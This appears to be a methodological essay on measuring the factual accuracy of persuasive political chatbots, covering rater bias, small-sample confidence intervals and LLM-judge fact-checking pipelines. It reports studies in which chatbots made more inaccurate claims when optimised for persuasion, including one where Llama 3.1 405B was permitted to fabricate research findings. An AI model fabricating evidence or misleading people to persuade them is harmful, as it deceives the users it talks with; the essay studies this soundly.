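The Polish figure is for the standard instructions. The Canadian figure also includes a version where the researchers told the chatbot to avoid facts. In a fourth experiment, about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, the chatbots for and against the measure did not differ significantly.

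These are differences in average scores, so they do not measure the share of claims that were false. Lin and colleagues' regression implies that the American gap narrowed during the conversation, from about 35 points in the first message to about 9 in the fourth, mostly because the pro-Trump chatbot became more accurate.

Lin and colleagues then had 12 other language models write first replies to 400 of the American participants. The pro-Trump replies scored lower for every model, by 49 points on average. The gap therefore probably didn't come from a peculiarity of the original chatbot. It could still have come from a biased rater, because Sonar Huge scored these replies as well.

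### Did the ratings lean to one side?

A skeptic could argue that the rating model, or the websites it searched, treated Trump's side more harshly. Some of the example ratings published by Lin and colleagues support part of this objection. The model often marked messages down for being one-sided, which is different from being false. It gave a score of 20 to a pro-Trump message about Diana Reyes, a Las Vegas mother whose son had used a voucher to attend a private school. In its explanation, the model criticized the message for leaving out the drawbacks of Trump's policies but did not address whether Reyes exists, which a fact-checker would want to know first. Another pro-Trump message scored 20 for suggesting that his policies could help businesses develop cleaner technology, which is a prediction.

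One referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* asked in the peer review file whether a chatbot's statement that Trump managed the pandemic effectively is a factual claim or a subjective argument that nobody can fact-check.

The model also marked down pro-Harris messages for being one-sided. It gave 0 to one that praised her transparency and respect for the law, calling it subjective and heavily biased. Marking down one-sided messages would explain the gap only if the pro-Trump messages were more one-sided or the model found more criticism of Trump online. More criticism could mean that journalists are biased against him or that he has done more to deserve it, and we can't tell which from the scores.

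The Canadian results fit the objection in one respect, because the gap was larger when the messages gave a rater less to verify. It was about 2 points with the standard instructions and about 7 when the chatbots had to avoid facts. But in Poland, the instruction to avoid facts made little difference.

Lin and colleagues offer two checks on the ratings. In the first, a related model, Sonar Pro, rated the 207 articles from the 2021 study. Its scores correlated at 0.79 with the average of the three fact-checkers' ratings. Its correlation with individual fact-checkers averaged 0.69, compared with 0.62 between the fact-checkers themselves. Among the articles they rated unanimously, a randomly chosen true article had a 97 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one that was not true.

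This is strong evidence that Sonar Pro can rate news articles about as well as a professional. It is weaker evidence that Sonar Huge was fair to both sides, since it concerns another model and another kind of text. A high correlation can also coexist with a large bias. For example, a rater might match the fact-checkers perfectly except that she takes 22.5 points off every item that favors the right. If half the items favor the right, and the fact-checkers' scores have a standard deviation of 25 and are unrelated to politics, her scores would still correlate with theirs at 0.91. And if the fact-checkers were themselves biased, matching them would not show that a rater was fair.

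In the second check, 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans read 80 of the chatbots' statements together with the model's evaluations, and rated their agreement with each evaluation on a six-point scale. Average agreement was above the midpoint for all 80 and 4.37 overall. Lin and colleagues conclude that bias in the ratings can't explain the gap. That is too strong, because the participants did not rate the statements independently. They saw the model's score and a confident explanation first, and may have gone along with them. An overall average can also hide a split between the parties. If Democrats had averaged 5.3 and Republicans 3.4, the overall average would still have been 4.37, even though Republicans leaned toward disagreement.

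The comparison between countries is better evidence against a general bias against right-wing claims. A rater that scored all such claims 20 points too low should have produced large gaps in Canada and Poland as well. A bias specific to Trump or to American sources is still possible.

There are also plausible reasons for a real difference. Waldron reports that Gordon Pennycook, one of the senior researchers, links the gap to repeated findings that right-leaning social media users share more inaccuracies than left-leaning ones. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* suggests that the chatbots exploit imbalances in language models' knowledge. Pennycook's explanation also depends on someone's accuracy ratings, so it will not persuade people who distrust fact-checkers in general. According to a survey that Allen and colleagues cite, that includes 70 percent of Republicans.

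In their own data, Democrats' ratings were closer to the fact-checkers' than Republicans' ratings were. That could mean the fact-checkers lean left or that the Democrats in this sample judged the articles better. The same difference appeared for articles that weren't about politics, which is hard to explain by political bias alone. Markowitz and colleagues looked for bias by comparing fact-checks of Trump with those of Joe Biden's first 100 days, and found no sign of it. But they had only 11 PolitiFact statements for Biden, and they compared which statements the organizations checked, not how harshly the organizations rated them.

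The pro-Trump chatbot probably really was less accurate. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the scores mix false statements with opinions, predictions and omissions.

### Testing raters for political bias

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by extracting the factual claims first and having people from both parties rate them independently, without scores from a model. Those raters should look for evidence before they decide. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) reports that crowd workers who searched for evidence, or reviewed evidence others found, showed less partisan bias.

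Researchers can also test for partisan bias with invented pairs of claims that differ only in the party they mention, such as "Unemployment fell under the Democratic governor" and "Unemployment fell under the Republican governor". The evidence for each claim should be equally strong, so fair raters should give both the same verdict. Each rater should see only one claim from a pair, because someone who sees both will guess the purpose of the test.

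Researchers can report results separately for each group of raters. Suppose left-leaning raters judge 10 percent of a conservative chatbot's claims false and 4 percent of a liberal one's, while right-leaning raters judge 7 and 5 percent false. The groups disagree about whether the gap is 6 points or 2, but both find the conservative chatbot less accurate. If the right-leaning raters had instead judged 4 and 6 percent false, the groups would disagree about which chatbot was more accurate.

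## How much a small sample can show

Even if a fact-checker makes no mistakes and finds no errors in the 128 claims she reads, there may still be errors among the thousands she did not read.

The 128 claims from the 2024 conspiracy study make a good worked example. The usual calculations assume random selection, but Costello and colleagues took these claims from example conversations, so the results show what a random sample of that size could establish, not how often GPT-4 Turbo was wrong in that study.

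### No errors in the sample

Let p be the share of the chatbot's claims in a study that are false. If n claims are drawn at random and are independent, the probability that all of them are true is (1 − p)^n. With 128 claims, this probability is 53 percent if p is 0.5 percent, 28 percent if p is 1 percent, and about 0.1 percent if p is 5 percent. A sample of 128 claims without errors would therefore not be surprising if one claim in 100 were false, but it would be very surprising if one in 20 were.

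To find an upper bound, researchers look for the rate at which a sample without errors would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 128, this gives a one-sided 95 percent upper bound of 2.3 percent. If researchers drew many random samples and calculated a bound from each, at least 95 percent of the bounds would be at or above the true rate. A two-sided 95 percent interval allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end, so its upper limit is a little higher, at 2.8 percent.

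The one-sided bound has a shortcut. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 128 claims, 3/n is also 2.3 percent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that no patient had died or suffered complications in their series of operations. The paper advises using the rule for samples of more than 30. At 30, the rule gives 10 percent and the exact bound is 9.5 percent.

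The upper bound accounts only for chance in which claims were sampled. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises people who summarize medical trials to ask two questions when a trial reports no side effects: how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The first question matters just as much when checking a chatbot's claims. If a fact-checker recognizes only half of the false claims she reads, finding none in 128 claims puts the upper bound at 4.6 percent instead of 2.3.

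### One error in the sample

The fact-checker in the 2024 study rated one of the 128 claims misleading and none false. If misleading claims count as errors, the error rate in the sample is 0.8 percent.

Statistics textbooks usually give this formula for a 95 percent confidence interval, where p̂ is the error rate in the sample:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The Wald confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the averages of large random samples approximately follow a normal curve. For one error in 128 claims, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.7 to 2.3 percent. A negative error rate is impossible, and the upper limit is too low. The result is worse when there are no errors, because the margin of error is then zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0 percent, which wrongly implies that the study has proved the chatbot never makes a mistake.

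The formula fails because it estimates the uncertainty from the observed error rate. When errors are rare, a sample that happens to contain few of them also makes the uncertainty look small. If the true rate is 1 percent, 28 percent of random samples of 128 claims contain no errors, and each gives an interval from 0 to 0. The supposed 95 percent interval then contains the true rate only about 72 percent of the time, a percentage called its coverage.

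A larger sample does not reliably solve the problem. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports that, for a true rate of 0.5 percent, the coverage of the textbook interval falls from 94.5 percent with a sample of 591 to 79.2 percent with a sample of 592. About 15 percent of samples that size contain exactly one error. The interval from such a sample ends just above 0.5 percent with 591 observations but just below it with 592, so it no longer includes the true rate.

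The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, avoids the normal curve. Its upper limit is the rate at which a sample would have a 2.5 percent chance of containing as few errors as the researchers found, or fewer. Its lower limit is the rate at which a sample would have a 2.5 percent chance of containing as many errors as they found, or more. For one error in 128, the upper limit solves this equation:

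(1 − p)^128 + 128p(1 − p)^127 = 0.025

The first term is the probability of no errors and the second is the probability of exactly one. The solution is 4.3 percent. The lower limit solves 1 − (1 − p)^128 = 0.025, which gives 0.02 percent.

The Wilson interval keeps the normal curve but calculates the uncertainty from each possible true rate instead of the observed one. It contains every p for which the difference between p̂ and p is no more than 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If x is the number of errors and z is 1.96, its limits are:

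[x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

The table gives two-sided 95 percent intervals for 128 independent, randomly drawn claims.

| Method | No errors | One error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Textbook normal | 0% to 0% | −0.7% to 2.3% |
| Wilson | 0% to 2.9% | 0.1% to 4.3% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 2.8% | 0.02% to 4.3% |

Statisticians often prefer the Wilson interval because the exact one tends to be wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval as one of two methods for samples of up to 40, and consider it about as good as their preferred method for larger ones. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also recommend it for tests of language models. They simulated models whose true accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 percent. With 100 test questions, the textbook 95 percent interval contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the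 time, and with fewer questions it did so less often.

Some researchers use the bootstrap instead. They draw thousands of new samples from their own sample, with repeats allowed, and see how much the result varies. The bootstrap does not help with rare errors, because resampling 128 true claims never produces a false one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that in tests on yes-or-no data with samples of 15 to 100, coverage averaged 82.5 percent for the bootstrap and 95.3 percent for Wilson. The lowest coverage in any test was 16.6 percent for the bootstrap and 90.8 percent for Wilson.

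Brown and colleagues note that the Wilson interval's coverage drops sharply for some error rates close to zero. In the example, its lower limit after one error is 0.14 percent. If the true rate is just under that, about 16 percent of samples will contain at least one error, and their intervals will lie entirely above the true rate, so coverage is only 84 percent. The exact interval's coverage never falls below 95 percent, which makes it the safer choice for a study with almost no errors. The choice makes little difference to the upper limit, which most readers will care about more.

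### Claims from the same conversation

The intervals so far assume that claims are independent, but claims from the same conversation tend to be alike in whether they are true. Researchers measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if errors do not cluster within conversations, and 1 if the claims in each conversation are either all true or all false. Suppose 2 percent of all claims are false. If ρ is 0.1 and one claim in a conversation is false, another claim there has about a 12 percent chance of being false. If ρ is 0.3, the chance is about 31 percent.

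Let v be the variance of a single claim, scored 1 if false and 0 if true. The number of false claims among m independent claims has a variance of mv. If the claims come from one conversation, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds another ρv, so the variance becomes:

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which sampling whole conversations increases the variance. Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent claims that would provide the same precision.

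Costello and colleagues do not state whether the 128 claims came from 11 conversations. If they did, there were 11.6 claims per conversation on average. The table shows the upper bound if none of the claims are false. The values of ρ are assumptions, because nobody can estimate ρ from a sample with no errors.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective claims | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
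| 0 | 1.0 | 128 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 62 | 4.7% |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 31 | 9.3% |
| 1 | 11.6 | 11 | 23.8% |

These bounds are rough, because the design effect describes how much an error rate varies between samples, not how often a sample contains no errors. A more detailed model draws each conversation's error rate from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. This gives a bound of about 3.5 percent for a ρ of 0.1 and 5.8 percent for a ρ of 0.3, both still well above 2.3 percent.

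Larger checks give a rough idea of ρ. In the experiment with 1,448 conversations in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the 545 inaccurate claims came from 367 conversations. If the errors had been independent and the conversations equally long, about 460 conversations would have contained at least one error. The beta model reproduces the observed 367 with a ρ of about 0.08. The real value may be smaller, since differences in length would also concentrate the errors in fewer conversations, and it could differ for a chatbot that argues about conspiracy theories.

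Researchers can avoid assuming a value for ρ by counting conversations instead of claims. If 11 randomly chosen conversations contain no false claims, the formula for zero errors gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/11), or about 24 percent, on the share of all conversations that contain one. If misleading claims also count as errors, one of the 11 conversations had an error, and the exact two-sided interval runs from 0.2 to 41 percent, which is very wide for a study whose headline figure was 99.2 percent.

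A common correction for the textbook interval, the clustered standard error, estimates the correlation from the sample. If the sample contains no errors, it has no variation to measure, and the corrected interval still runs from 0 to 0. Bowyer and colleagues tested the correction on simulated exam questions that were grouped, such as several questions about the same passage, and its coverage was still too low in small samples. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian analysis that modeled the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. But they generated the data from the same model they used in that analysis, an advantage researchers don't have with real conversations.

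Spreading the same number of claims over more conversations helps much more than any correction. If a fact-checker reads two random claims from each of 64 conversations instead of 11 or 12 claims from each of 11 conversations, the design effect for a ρ of 0.3 falls from 4.2 to 1.3. With no errors in 128 claims, the upper bound on the error rate falls from 9.3 percent to 3 percent. But the checker has to read more conversations for context, and researchers need to weight the claims if some conversations contain many more than others.

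### How many claims to check

Researchers can rearrange the formula for zero errors to find how many claims to check. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below p, they need to check n claims and find no errors, where n is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), rounded up.

The last two columns of the table are for a study that checks 12 claims per conversation and assumes a ρ of 0.1, which makes the design effect 2.1.

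| Rate to rule out | Independent claims | Claims, 12 per conversation | Conversations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 | 124 | 11 |
| 2% | 149 | 313 | 27 |
| 1% | 299 | 628 | 53 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,256 | 105 |

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use the same formula to plan small medical trials and note that researchers can choose a different confidence level. One of their examples is cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31 percent of patients. If seven patients take the drug with a protective treatment and none lose their hearing, researchers can be 90 percent confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31 percent. That is enough to decide whether a larger trial is worthwhile. For a chatbot, 90 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of claims are false would require 230 independent claims, instead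 of the 299 needed for 95 percent confidence.

These plans work only if the checker finds no errors, which may be unlikely even for an accurate chatbot. If the true error rate is 0.5 percent, a sample of 299 claims has only a 22 percent chance of containing no errors. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, the chance is 74 percent. Researchers can instead plan for one error, but they then need 473 independent claims to conclude that the rate is below 1 percent.

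The researchers have to choose between the two plans in advance. Suppose they check 299 claims, find one error, and only then decide to continue to 473. If the true error rate is exactly 1 percent, they have two chances to conclude wrongly that it is lower, which raises the probability of that mistake from 5 to about 7.6 percent.

An upper bound close to the true rate requires a far larger sample. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, calculates how many animals inspectors need to examine. If 1 percent of the animals have a problem, inspectors need 29,799 for an expected 95 percent upper bound of 1.1 percent. If 5 percent do, 312 are enough for an expected bound of 7.5 percent, but a bound of 5.5 percent takes 5,711. The same figures apply to independent claims, and few research budgets would cover professional fact-checks of nearly 30,000.

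A small study needs to check fewer claims than these formulas suggest, because the formulas assume an unlimited supply of claims. Suppose a chatbot made only 600 claims in an experiment, and a checker finds no errors in a random sample of 299. If five of the 600 were false, the sample would have only about a 3 percent chance of missing all five. She can therefore be 95 percent confident that no more than four of the 600 (0.7 percent) are false. The 128 claims in the 2024 study were probably less than 1 percent of the total, so this adjustment would make almost no difference there.

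Comparing two chatbots takes more claims than putting a bound on one. Researchers usually plan for 80 percent power, which means that if the chatbots' error rates really differ by the expected amount, the study has an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For true error rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of independent claims per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

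The 1.96 is for a significance level of 5 percent and the 0.84 is for 80 percent power. For error rates of 1 and 3 percent, the formula gives 764 claims per group, and a slightly more precise version gives about 770. With 12 claims per conversation and a ρ of 0.1, each group needs roughly 1,600 claims from 135 conversations. With 128 independent claims per group, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, would detect the difference about 7 percent of the time. If a study of that size found no significant difference, it would provide almost no evidence about whether one chatbot made three times as many false claims as the other.

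Large differences are much easier to detect. In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, 22.8 percent of standard GPT-4o's claims were false when it argued for a conspiracy theory, compared with 4.5 percent when it argued against one. About 55 independent claims per group would have been enough to detect a difference of that size.

### Bayesian analysis

A confidence interval uses only the sample. In a Bayesian analysis, researchers also state what they believed about the error rate before seeing the sample, as a probability distribution called the prior. They combine this prior with the results to get an updated distribution called the posterior.

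The usual prior for an error rate is a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b. Researchers can treat these as counts from an imaginary earlier check in which a claims were false and b were true. If they then check n claims and find x false, they add the real counts to the imaginary ones, and the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters a + x and b + n − x. Its mean, (a + x)/(a + b + n), is also the probability that the next randomly chosen claim will be false.

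The table shows the results for a sample of 128 claims with no false ones, again assuming independent random draws. The first two priors are standard choices for researchers who do not want to favor any particular rate. The other two are invented to represent the views of a skeptic and an optimist.

| Prior | a, b | Average of posterior | 95% chance that the rate is below |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uniform (all rates equally likely) | 1, 1 | 0.8% | 2.3% |
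| Jeffreys (more weight near 0% and 100%) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Skeptic (expects 5% false) | 5, 95 | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| Optimist (expects 0.5% false) | 1, 199 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

A uniform prior gives almost the same upper bound as the 3/n rule, but this bound can be read directly as a probability. Given the prior and the sample, the error rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 2.3 percent. People often misread ordinary confidence intervals this way.

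The table also shows how strongly the result depends on the prior. The skeptic's bound is more than four times the optimist's, although both saw the same 128 claims, and even the two supposedly neutral priors give different bounds. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show the same dependence with a hypothetical new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs visible on X-rays. None of the 167 patients who take it has a serious reaction. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent. With a prior based on an older agent that causes such reactions in 0.15 percent of patients, the bound is 0.11 percent.

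Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that only the test results determine their intervals. That works well when a model gets a sizable share of the questions wrong. For rare events, Winkler and colleagues consider uniform priors unrealistic, because such priors assign a 50 percent probability to rates above one half. Few people who had used GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 would have thought it as likely as not that most of its claims were false. Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior that reflects what the researchers know. But researchers who want their chatbot to look accurate can choose an optimistic prior, and a sample of 128 claims is too small to correct it.

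A Bayesian analysis is most useful when someone needs the error rate for a further calculation. Winkler and colleagues use the case of a newborn, Casey, to show why an upper bound is a poor choice for this. She was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her parents needed to know how likely she was to have the disorder, which depended on the test's false positive rate. Using the upper bound from the 3/n rule put the probability at just under 2 percent, while using the average of the posterior put it at about 5 percent. The upper bound made her illness seem less likely because it assumed a higher rate of false positives, even though it had looked like the cautious choice.

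Researchers can make the same mistake with chatbots. Suppose a random check of 128 claims finds none false, and researchers want to know how many of the 15,000 claims participants read were false. Multiplying 15,000 by the upper bound of 2.3 percent gives about 350, which is close to a worst case. With a uniform prior, the expected number is about 115. The skeptic would expect about 330 and the optimist about 45. Researchers who publish such an estimate should therefore state their prior and show how the answer changes with a less favorable one.

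## Using a language model to check every claim

A language model with a search engine can check far more claims than people can. Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues used two versions of GPT-4o to extract and rate 466,769 claims for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). At ten minutes per claim and 2,000 hours a year, a human fact-checker would have needed about 39 years to check them all.

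Researchers who check every claim in their study have no sampling error, but the models that extract and rate the claims still make mistakes. How far readers can trust the final percentage therefore depends mostly on how well the researchers checked the models' work against work done by people.

### The extraction and search pipeline

The 2025 study consisted of three experiments in the United Kingdom between December 2024 and May 2025. In total, 42,357 people took part, some more than once, for 76,977 participations. Each participant in the treatment groups rated a political position, such as lifting the two-child cap on benefits, talked with a chatbot that tried to win support for it, and rated it again. The chatbots ran on 19 language models, from very small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies to each conversation. These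 included telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, and presenting facts and evidence (the information strategy).

GPT-4o then read each chatbot message and listed its factual claims. It had to keep any place, date, source or qualification that affected the meaning, and phrase each claim so that someone could check it without seeing the message. It also had to leave out obvious statements and common knowledge, which probably raised the error rate. It found an average of 0.7 claims per message across 668,823 messages, so at least 30 percent of the messages contained none.

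Next, a version of GPT-4o that can search the web rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, with a short explanation and links to its sources. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.

This LLM judge received one claim at a time, without the rest of the conversation. Its ratings were therefore blind to which model had written the claim and which strategy the chatbot was using, unless the claim itself contained a clue. But without the participant's question, the judge could not recognize a claim that was accurate in itself but misleading as an answer.

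The judge's instructions did not include the date of the conversation. The researchers ran the checks between April 1 and May 18, 2025, starting about four months after the earliest conversations. If a chatbot gave the latest unemployment figure in December and the extracted claim had no date, the judge could have compared it with a newer figure and marked it wrong.

The judge also had no separate label for claims it could not verify. It had to give every claim a number, and the instructions did not specify which number to use when the search found nothing.

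### Accuracy in the 2025 experiments

The claims had an average score of 77, and 81 percent scored above 50. These figures combine very different models. Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, accuracy rose about 5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the computation used to build the model. Commercial models did not follow this pattern. In the second experiment, the judge rated more than 30 percent of GPT-4.5's claims inaccurate, about the same as for a version of Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, more than two years older than GPT-4.5, had an error rate about 13 percentage points lower.

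Accuracy also depended on the chatbot's instructions. The information strategy was the most persuasive of the eight, but it made the most persuasive models less accurate. The table gives the average percentage of accurate claims per conversation.

| Model | Other strategies | Information strategy |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o (March 2025), third experiment | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
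| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

GPT-4.5 was 12 to 16 points more accurate in the third experiment than in the second. Both experiments used the same issues and the same eight strategies, and each had more than a thousand conversations with GPT-4.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI may have changed the model between the experiments, or the judge or its search results may have changed. Because this gap is about as large as the effect of the information strategy, comparisons between models from different experiments need care. Comparisons between strategies are safer because the researchers assigned strategies at random within each experiment.

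The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, strategy and training. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness. These contained 22.5 claims on average, of which the judge rated 30 percent inaccurate. The averages for all conversations in this analysis were 5.6 claims and 16 percent. The error rate less than doubled, but the number of inaccurate claims per conversation rose from about 0.9 to nearly 7. The number of inaccurate claims would matter more than the percentage to someone worried about misinforming participants.

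### Falsehoods or claims that are hard to verify?

The judge may have scored some claims low because it couldn't find evidence for them. Under the information strategy, the chatbot was told to focus on "NEW information that they are unlikely to be aware of" and to cite specific studies. Little-known facts are harder to find online, so the judge may have scored more of them at 50 or below even when they were true.

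In an extreme case, low scores for true claims that the judge could not verify could explain the whole fall in GPT-4o's accuracy from 78 to 62 percent. Suppose 15 percent of its claims were false under every strategy, and these unverified true claims made up another 7 percent of all claims under the other strategies and 23 percent under the information strategy. Accuracy would then be 78 and 62 percent, even though the share of false claims was the same. That is unlikely, because a model pushed to produce obscure facts and studies will probably invent more of them. But we can't tell from the scores how much of the 16-point fall came from false claims.

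The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated their analysis with average scores instead of the share of claims scoring above 50, so it doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off. Unverifiable claims could still be a problem, because low scores for them would also reduce the average.

One part of the second experiment unintentionally tests the judge. The researchers told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, that it was free to fabricate data and research findings whenever this would be more persuasive than the truth. Its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher than with the ordinary information strategy, and it was no more persuasive. The researchers treat this as some evidence that inaccurate claims are a by-product of persuasive chatbots rather than the reason they persuade.

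But a 2.5-point increase is surprisingly small for a model with permission to lie. Llama may have mostly ignored the permission, or it may already have been inventing nearly as much under the ordinary instructions. The judge may also have accepted many inventions because they sounded plausible and resembled real findings. A fact-checker could find out by tracing the sources of a few hundred claims from each group.

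### The comparison with human fact-checkers

To test the pipeline, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared its results for 198 chatbot messages with the average of two professional fact-checkers' results. The correlation was 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy (95 percent confidence interval 0.79 to 0.88).

The judge's accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with one professional fact-checker's scores and at 0.69 with the other's, while the two fact-checkers' scores correlated with each other at 0.67. The judge therefore agreed with each fact-checker at least as well as they agreed with each other, which is good evidence that it can distinguish a mostly accurate message from a mostly inaccurate one.

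However, the correlation would probably have been lower for a random sample of messages. The researchers chose messages whose judge scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100. This gave the fact-checkers enough inaccurate messages to examine, but the wide range of scores also raised the correlation.

We can estimate the size of this effect. Let s be the standard deviation of the judge's scores, and e the typical size of the differences between the fact-checkers' scores and the scores we would predict from the judge's. If a one-point increase in the judge's score goes with a one-point increase in the fact-checkers' score on average, the correlation is:

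r = s / √(s² + e²)

Scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29. A correlation of 0.84 then implies that e is about 19 points. With the same e, the correlation would be 0.62 if the judge's scores had a standard deviation of 15, and 0.47 if it were 10. The judge would be no worse in these cases, but it would seem worse to a reader who saw only the correlation. The 0.84 is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge distinguishes between messages that are nearly all accurate.

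The correlation also doesn't show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient on average. For the 81 percent figure, it would be more useful to know how often the judge and the fact-checkers put a claim on the same side of 50.

Comparing whole messages can also hide mistakes about individual claims. Suppose a message contains one true claim and one false one. The judge gives the true claim 0 and the false one 100, while the fact-checkers do the opposite. Both average 50, so they appear to agree perfectly even though the judge was wrong about both claims.

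The most important gap is that all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and none from GPT-4.5, Grok-3 or the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. If the judge was harsher on the dense, specific claims of newer models, this comparison could not have shown it. The researchers did not publish the raw conversations, to protect participants' privacy, so other people can't simply check messages from those models.

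A better test would use a random sample of claims from each model and strategy the researchers wanted to compare. It would need more than 198 messages, but far fewer than the full set, and the researchers could also use the results to correct for the judge's error rate.

### The same pipeline on GPT-5.6 Terra

Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr applied the pipeline to a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. They took 60 policies and the chatbot's information strategy from the 2025 study.

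They mainly wanted to know whether warnings reduce persuasion. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among participants who received no warning, by 13.1 points among those told that they were talking to an AI, and by only 6.3 points among those who also read about the chatbot's aim and instructions. The chatbot had the same instructions in all three groups, and the share of its claims that were accurate ranged only from 95.2 to 96.3 percent.

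Rauchfleisch and Jungherr extracted and rated the claims with the same models, prompts and cut-off as the 2025 researchers. They set the extractor's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero because the 2025 researchers had not specified a value. They ran the fact-checks on August 1, 2026, a day after the last conversations.

The extractor found 12,681 claims in 6,324 messages, or about two per message, nearly three times the 2025 average. The average score was 90.3, and 95.7 percent of claims scored above 50 (95 percent confidence interval: 95.3 to 96.1 percent). The interval accounts for the similarity of claims from the same conversation, but not for the judge's mistakes.

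The closest comparison from 2025 is the March version of GPT-4o with the information strategy, which averaged 62 percent accuracy per conversation. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 96.2 percent. If the judge was equally reliable both times, the error rate fell by about 90 percent in little more than a year.

### Effects of the cut-off

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report how the scores were distributed, so we can see what would have happened with other rules.

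| Score needed to count as accurate | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90 or more | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| Above 50 | 95.7% | 4.3% |
| 50 or more | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| Above 0 | 98.1% | 1.9% |

The error rate depends heavily on whether a score of exactly 50 counts as accurate. Of the 545 claims that fell short of the standard cut-off, 284 scored exactly 50, so counting them as accurate roughly halves the error rate. A judge that scored every claim one point higher would have had the same effect, with no change in its correlation with human ratings.

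Only 12 claims scored between 21 and 49, while 241 scored zero, so the judge apparently did not use the lower half of the scale for degrees of inaccuracy. It may have given 50 to claims it couldn't settle, such as those with conflicting evidence or none. If so, most of the claims it counted as inaccurate were unresolved rather than false. The judge explained each score, so a person could read all 284 explanations and separate the claims that were partly wrong from those the judge could not verify.

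The cut-off also matters when we compare studies. With the cut-off of 40 used in Costello and colleagues' 2026 experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate would be about 2 percent instead of 4.3 percent.

The 26 percent of claims with scores from 51 to 89 all count as accurate, but a score of 70 could mean that the chatbot rounded a figure generously, used an old statistic or left out an important exception. If a fact-checker found one in ten of these claims misleading and counted those as errors, the error rate would rise by 2.6 points, to nearly 7 percent.

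The error rate is also much higher per conversation than per claim. Of the 1,448 conversations that contained claims, 367 (25 percent) had at least one with a score of 50 or below. In 83 conversations, fewer than 80 percent of the claims were accurate. If a score of 50 counted as accurate, there would be only 261 inaccurate claims, so at most 18 percent of conversations could contain one. The same ratings could therefore produce an error rate of 2, 4, 18 or 25 percent.

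### Comparing the 2025 and 2026 results

GPT-5.6 Terra is probably more accurate than the models of early 2025. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that newer models may provide more information without the same loss of accuracy. But they point out that their comparison was not controlled. They chose policies on which the 2025 chatbots had been especially persuasive, and their participants could exchange at most six rounds of messages instead of ten.

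The same pipeline may not have been equally accurate both times, because by 2026 a much older model was judging a newer one. GPT-4o has to rely on search results for anything that happened after its training, so it may reject a correct claim about a recent law because it finds only pages about the old law. It may also miss more of the newer model's errors. An older chatbot might invent a study, which a search can expose, while a newer one might cite a real study and slightly misstate its result. A judge that finds the study but does not check the claimed result against it would accept the claim.

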